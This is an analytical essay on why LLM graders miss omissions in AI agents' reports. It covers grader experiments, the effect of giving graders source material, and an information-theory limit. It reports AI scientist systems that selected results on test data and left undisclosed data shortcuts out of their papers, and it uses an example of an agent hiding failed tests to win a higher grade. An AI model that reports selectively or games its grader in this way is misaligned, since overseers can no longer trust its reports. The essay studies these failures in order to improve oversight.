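The experiments on answer keys suggest why completeness is difficult. Chen and colleagues asked models to list every word, out of 15, that fits a mechanical rule. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an F1 of 0.26 when it listed the words directly and 0.999 when it wrote a short program to apply the rule. The model could express the rule in code, so its difficulty was in producing the complete list in one pass. This was a writing task, but a grader looking for omissions has to build a similar list of what the report should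 contain.

The study of mental-health chatbots that Fox and colleagues cite is an exception, so the pattern may not hold for every task and grader.

### Do stronger graders fix omissions more slowly?

The answer depends on how one measures improvement. With the same prompt, replacing the GPT-family grader with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised paired discrimination by 0.10 on omissions and 0.07 on false statements. But the distance from a perfect score shrank by 24% for omissions and 63% for false statements.

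The relevant figure for training is the average advantage of an intact note over a flawed one, which is 2d − 1 in a group of two. Switching to the stronger grader would raise this advantage from 0.17 to 0.37 for omissions and from 0.79 to 0.92 for false statements. The stronger grader would discourage omissions more than twice as much as the weaker one does, but less than half as much as it would discourage false statements.

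Chen and colleagues make a cleaner comparison with four sizes of one model family. The models either judged the 15 words one at a time or listed all the words that fit the rule.

| Parameters | F1, judging each word | F1, listing all words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

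Larger models were better at listing, but they were still worse at it than at judging. Reasoning made a bigger difference, almost closing the gap for GPT-5.1 on this task and reducing it from 0.08 to 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Reasoning helped less consistently when the models had to write tests for computer programs, where no simple rule determines what belongs. Opus's gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, while GPT-5.1 did not improve. An agent's test log is more like the word list, because it contains every item that could be missing. A capable grader given the log and enough room to reason might therefore find missing failures fairly well.

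Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger grader reduced all types of error by similar proportions, which seems to conflict with a persistent gap between omissions and false statements. But they counted only criteria that a grader wrongly credited, and most of those errors involved content that was wholly or partly missing. Their figures therefore show that errors over different kinds of missing content fell by similar proportions, but they don't establish that errors over omissions fell as fast as errors over false statements.

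### Do remedies for omissions work where general ones fail?

Asking graders about one fact at a time worked better than general remedies. On the 131 omissions that Fox and colleagues kept out of the optimisation, an ordinary grader given a list of facts and room to reason had a paired discrimination of 0.699. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact, without lengthy reasoning, achieved 0.786.

Asking for fact-by-fact checks instead of one overall score also helped more than changing the model. Gemini scored 0.668 on the same notes when it gave one overall score, and 0.798 as the fact checker in the simpler of two versions of the fact-by-fact pipeline. The GPT-family model scored 0.801 in that simpler version in a single run. In the fuller version, Gemini scored 0.824 and the GPT-family model scored 0.752.

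General remedies still helped somewhat, as reasoning alone closed almost half the gap between the ordinary grader and the separate verdicts. Some remedies aimed at omissions did little. Telling a grader to report omissions added only about 0.05, and Chen and colleagues found that sampling candidate words and then verifying each one produced answer keys no better than ones written in a single attempt.

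This test cannot fully separate the explanations, because checking facts one by one also changes the question the grader has to answer. Its success is consistent both with omission being a distinct problem and with graders being asked the wrong question.

Chen and colleagues studied a related problem, in which model-written tests wrongly rejected most correct programs. The most effective remedy was outside information, a program known to be correct. Discarding every set of tests that rejected this program cut the rate of wrong rejections to 5% or less, but left only 5% to 39% of the sets. For one model, using the program's outputs to repair the tests raised the usable share from 21% to 69%. That model had chosen useful inputs but had often worked out the wrong expected outputs.

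### Does training favour omission in particular?

The available training runs do not show that rewarding omission is separate from general grader weakness. When Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants, paltering (misleading with true statements) and unverified claims increased by almost the same amount, and false claims about missing features became several times as common. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with rubrics, judges found the answers more complete but less accurate, and the mix of errors that the graders credited barely changed during training.

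On one test, Li and colleagues' reward for truthfulness made answers more accurate but less complete. Training can therefore reduce false statements while increasing omissions, which general grader weakness would not explain. But the fault in that case lay in what the reward measured, and the missing facts were not unfavourable to the model being trained.

The shopping experiment is also a poor test of whether omission is distinct, because its grader could not check either kind of error.

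### What a grader needs to see

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of missing inputs by having the same models grade the same outputs with and without the material that the outputs had to respect, such as a source document. The three graders were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

One test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Another used answers in which people had marked the errors. The table shows the range across the three graders. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad claims a grader flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

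| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on claims | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| F1 for finding marked errors | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| Share of error-free text flagged | 73–80% | 25–57% |

Even the worst grader with the source did better on every row than the best grader without it. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that its passages did not say. Without the passages, Gemini found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it could also read them, it pointed out that one gave a price per square foot. The answer left out useful information but also made a false statement about the passages, so the case is not a pure omission.

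Most of the errors in these tests were false or unsupported statements, which limits what we can conclude about omissions. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that the source would help most with omissions in translations from English into German and Russian. Instead, graders that saw the source found a smaller share of the marked translation errors overall, by 7 and 11 percentage points. They suggest that the source drew the grader's attention to meaning in a language it reads less well. Of the 81 predictions the researchers recorded in advance and then tested, 32 met their thresholds.

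Access to the source was not always enough in other tasks either. On summaries of long documents, access raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar limit when models checked whether answers relied on documents that were no longer in force. Models given a registry of which documents replaced which did no better than a simple lookup in it. The researchers then deleted half of the registry's links. They expected the models to make up for this by reading both versions of a document, but the models lost about as many correct detections as they gained.

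Giving a grader the whole record can be expensive, so Kumar and colleagues also tried giving it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up about 11% of the source. The grader kept 98% of its recall (the share of errors it found), although false alarms rose slightly.

Showing the grader only the log entries closest to the report's claims would probably not work for omissions. In the five-test example, those entries are the three passes, so the excerpt would leave out the same two failures as the report. To catch omissions, entries have to be selected by their importance in the log, as when a model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing the note.

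Giving the grader an example of a good answer can also make it less accurate. On news summaries, a grader given the article wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. When it was also given a human-written summary, it wrongly flagged 70%, apparently because it treated true statements missing from the human summary as unsupported. A grader that compares an agent's report with a sample report written in advance might likewise flag an unexpected failure that the agent reported. However, a reference answer made grading more accurate when each question had a single correct answer.

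The last set of experiments tested what happens when a model acts on a poorly informed grader's feedback. The models had written responses that met 84% of the constraints in their instructions, such as limits on length. They then revised the responses once:

- After feedback from a grader that saw only the response, 70% of the constraints were met.
- After an instruction to revise, with no feedback, the figure was 87%.
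- After feedback from a grader that also saw the instructions, it was 88%.
- After an exact list of the failures from a program, it was 90%.

The grader that saw only the response led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. In a separate run with fewer responses, three rounds of its feedback lowered the share from 85% to 68%. No training took place, so this is indirect evidence about what a policy would learn. It does show that a grader without the relevant information can make responses worse, as well as miss errors.

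### Selective reporting by AI scientist systems

AI-written research papers are a closer match to the agent that reports only its successes. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. They invented a task in which a method must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the systems could not rely on published results.

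Each system runs several experiments and uses an internal scoring step to choose which one to pursue and report. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose between methods using training and validation data, and save the test data for a final check. Otherwise they may pick a method that did well on the test data by luck, and a reader who sees only that result cannot tell how many others they tried.

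Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test results and left the others unchanged. Over 200 trials in each condition, the scoring step chose as follows:

| System and experiment chosen | Original test results | Reversed test results |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
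| Agent Laboratory, worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The scoring steps therefore favoured good test results even when the other evidence contradicted them. Like best-of-n sampling, this changes which result gets reported without changing the model. It also shows that the selection process can produce a selective report even if the model that writes the paper hides nothing.

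Some papers also left out how the systems had obtained their results. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a sound method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. The logs and code showed that both systems had sometimes used only part of the data or generated their own, and some of the papers did not disclose this.

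Selective reporting did not appear in every test. When the researchers added errors that made results look worse on one of two equally valid measures, they found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended largely on which measure the prompt listed first.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a grader could detect these problems. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which ones had it. Its accuracy was 51.4%, close to chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74.0% when it also saw the logs and code.

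For selective reporting of the best test results, the grader's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70.0%. The share of cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%, while its false alarm rate hardly changed, from 25% to 27%. The improvement therefore came from better detection and not from objecting more readily.

These results suggest that missing inputs are a large part of the problem. But the grader still missed a third of the selective reports when it had the full record and a prompt describing that fault. A grader with general instructions might miss more. The researchers also had to insert examples of some of the other faults by hand, and these may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

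### What skill cannot recover

Suppose two agents submit identical reports describing three passed tests. One agent ran only those three, while the other ran five and left out the two that failed. A grader given only the report has the same input in both cases, so it can score them differently only by chance.

Kumar and colleagues relate this limit to the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory. Applied to a grader, it is:

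I(W; J) ≤ I(W; R)

W is what happened, R is everything the grader can see, and J is its verdict. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. A more skilful grader can make better use of R, but its verdict can't contain more information about W than R does. If 40% of reports with this exact wording hide failures, the best guess about any one of them is that it hides nothing, which is right 60% of the time. A more skilful grader can't improve on that rate or identify which tests failed.

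Skill helps a grader detect omissions if the report contains a clue. A careful grader might notice that the tests are numbered 1, 2 and 5, or that there are fewer tests than software of this kind normally needs. A grader that read several reports on the same task together might also notice that only one mentions failures.

A grader that is suspicious of omissions can change the incentive even when a report contains no clues that something is missing. In the invented example from the start, a grader gave 0.6 to reports that mentioned the two failures and 0.8 to reports that left them out. Suppose it also deducted 0.3 from any report that did not state how many tests the agent ran, which it could do without evidence that any test had failed. If the full reports state the total and the selective ones do not, the selective reports fall to 0.5 and training favours the full ones.

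An honest agent that ran three tests can avoid the deduction by stating the total. An agent that ran five can also avoid it by claiming that it ran three, but it is then making a false statement rather than just leaving something out. The grader can't detect the false total from the report alone, but it can if it also has the number of tests run from the log. Most graders are much better at checking a stated number than at finding a missing result.
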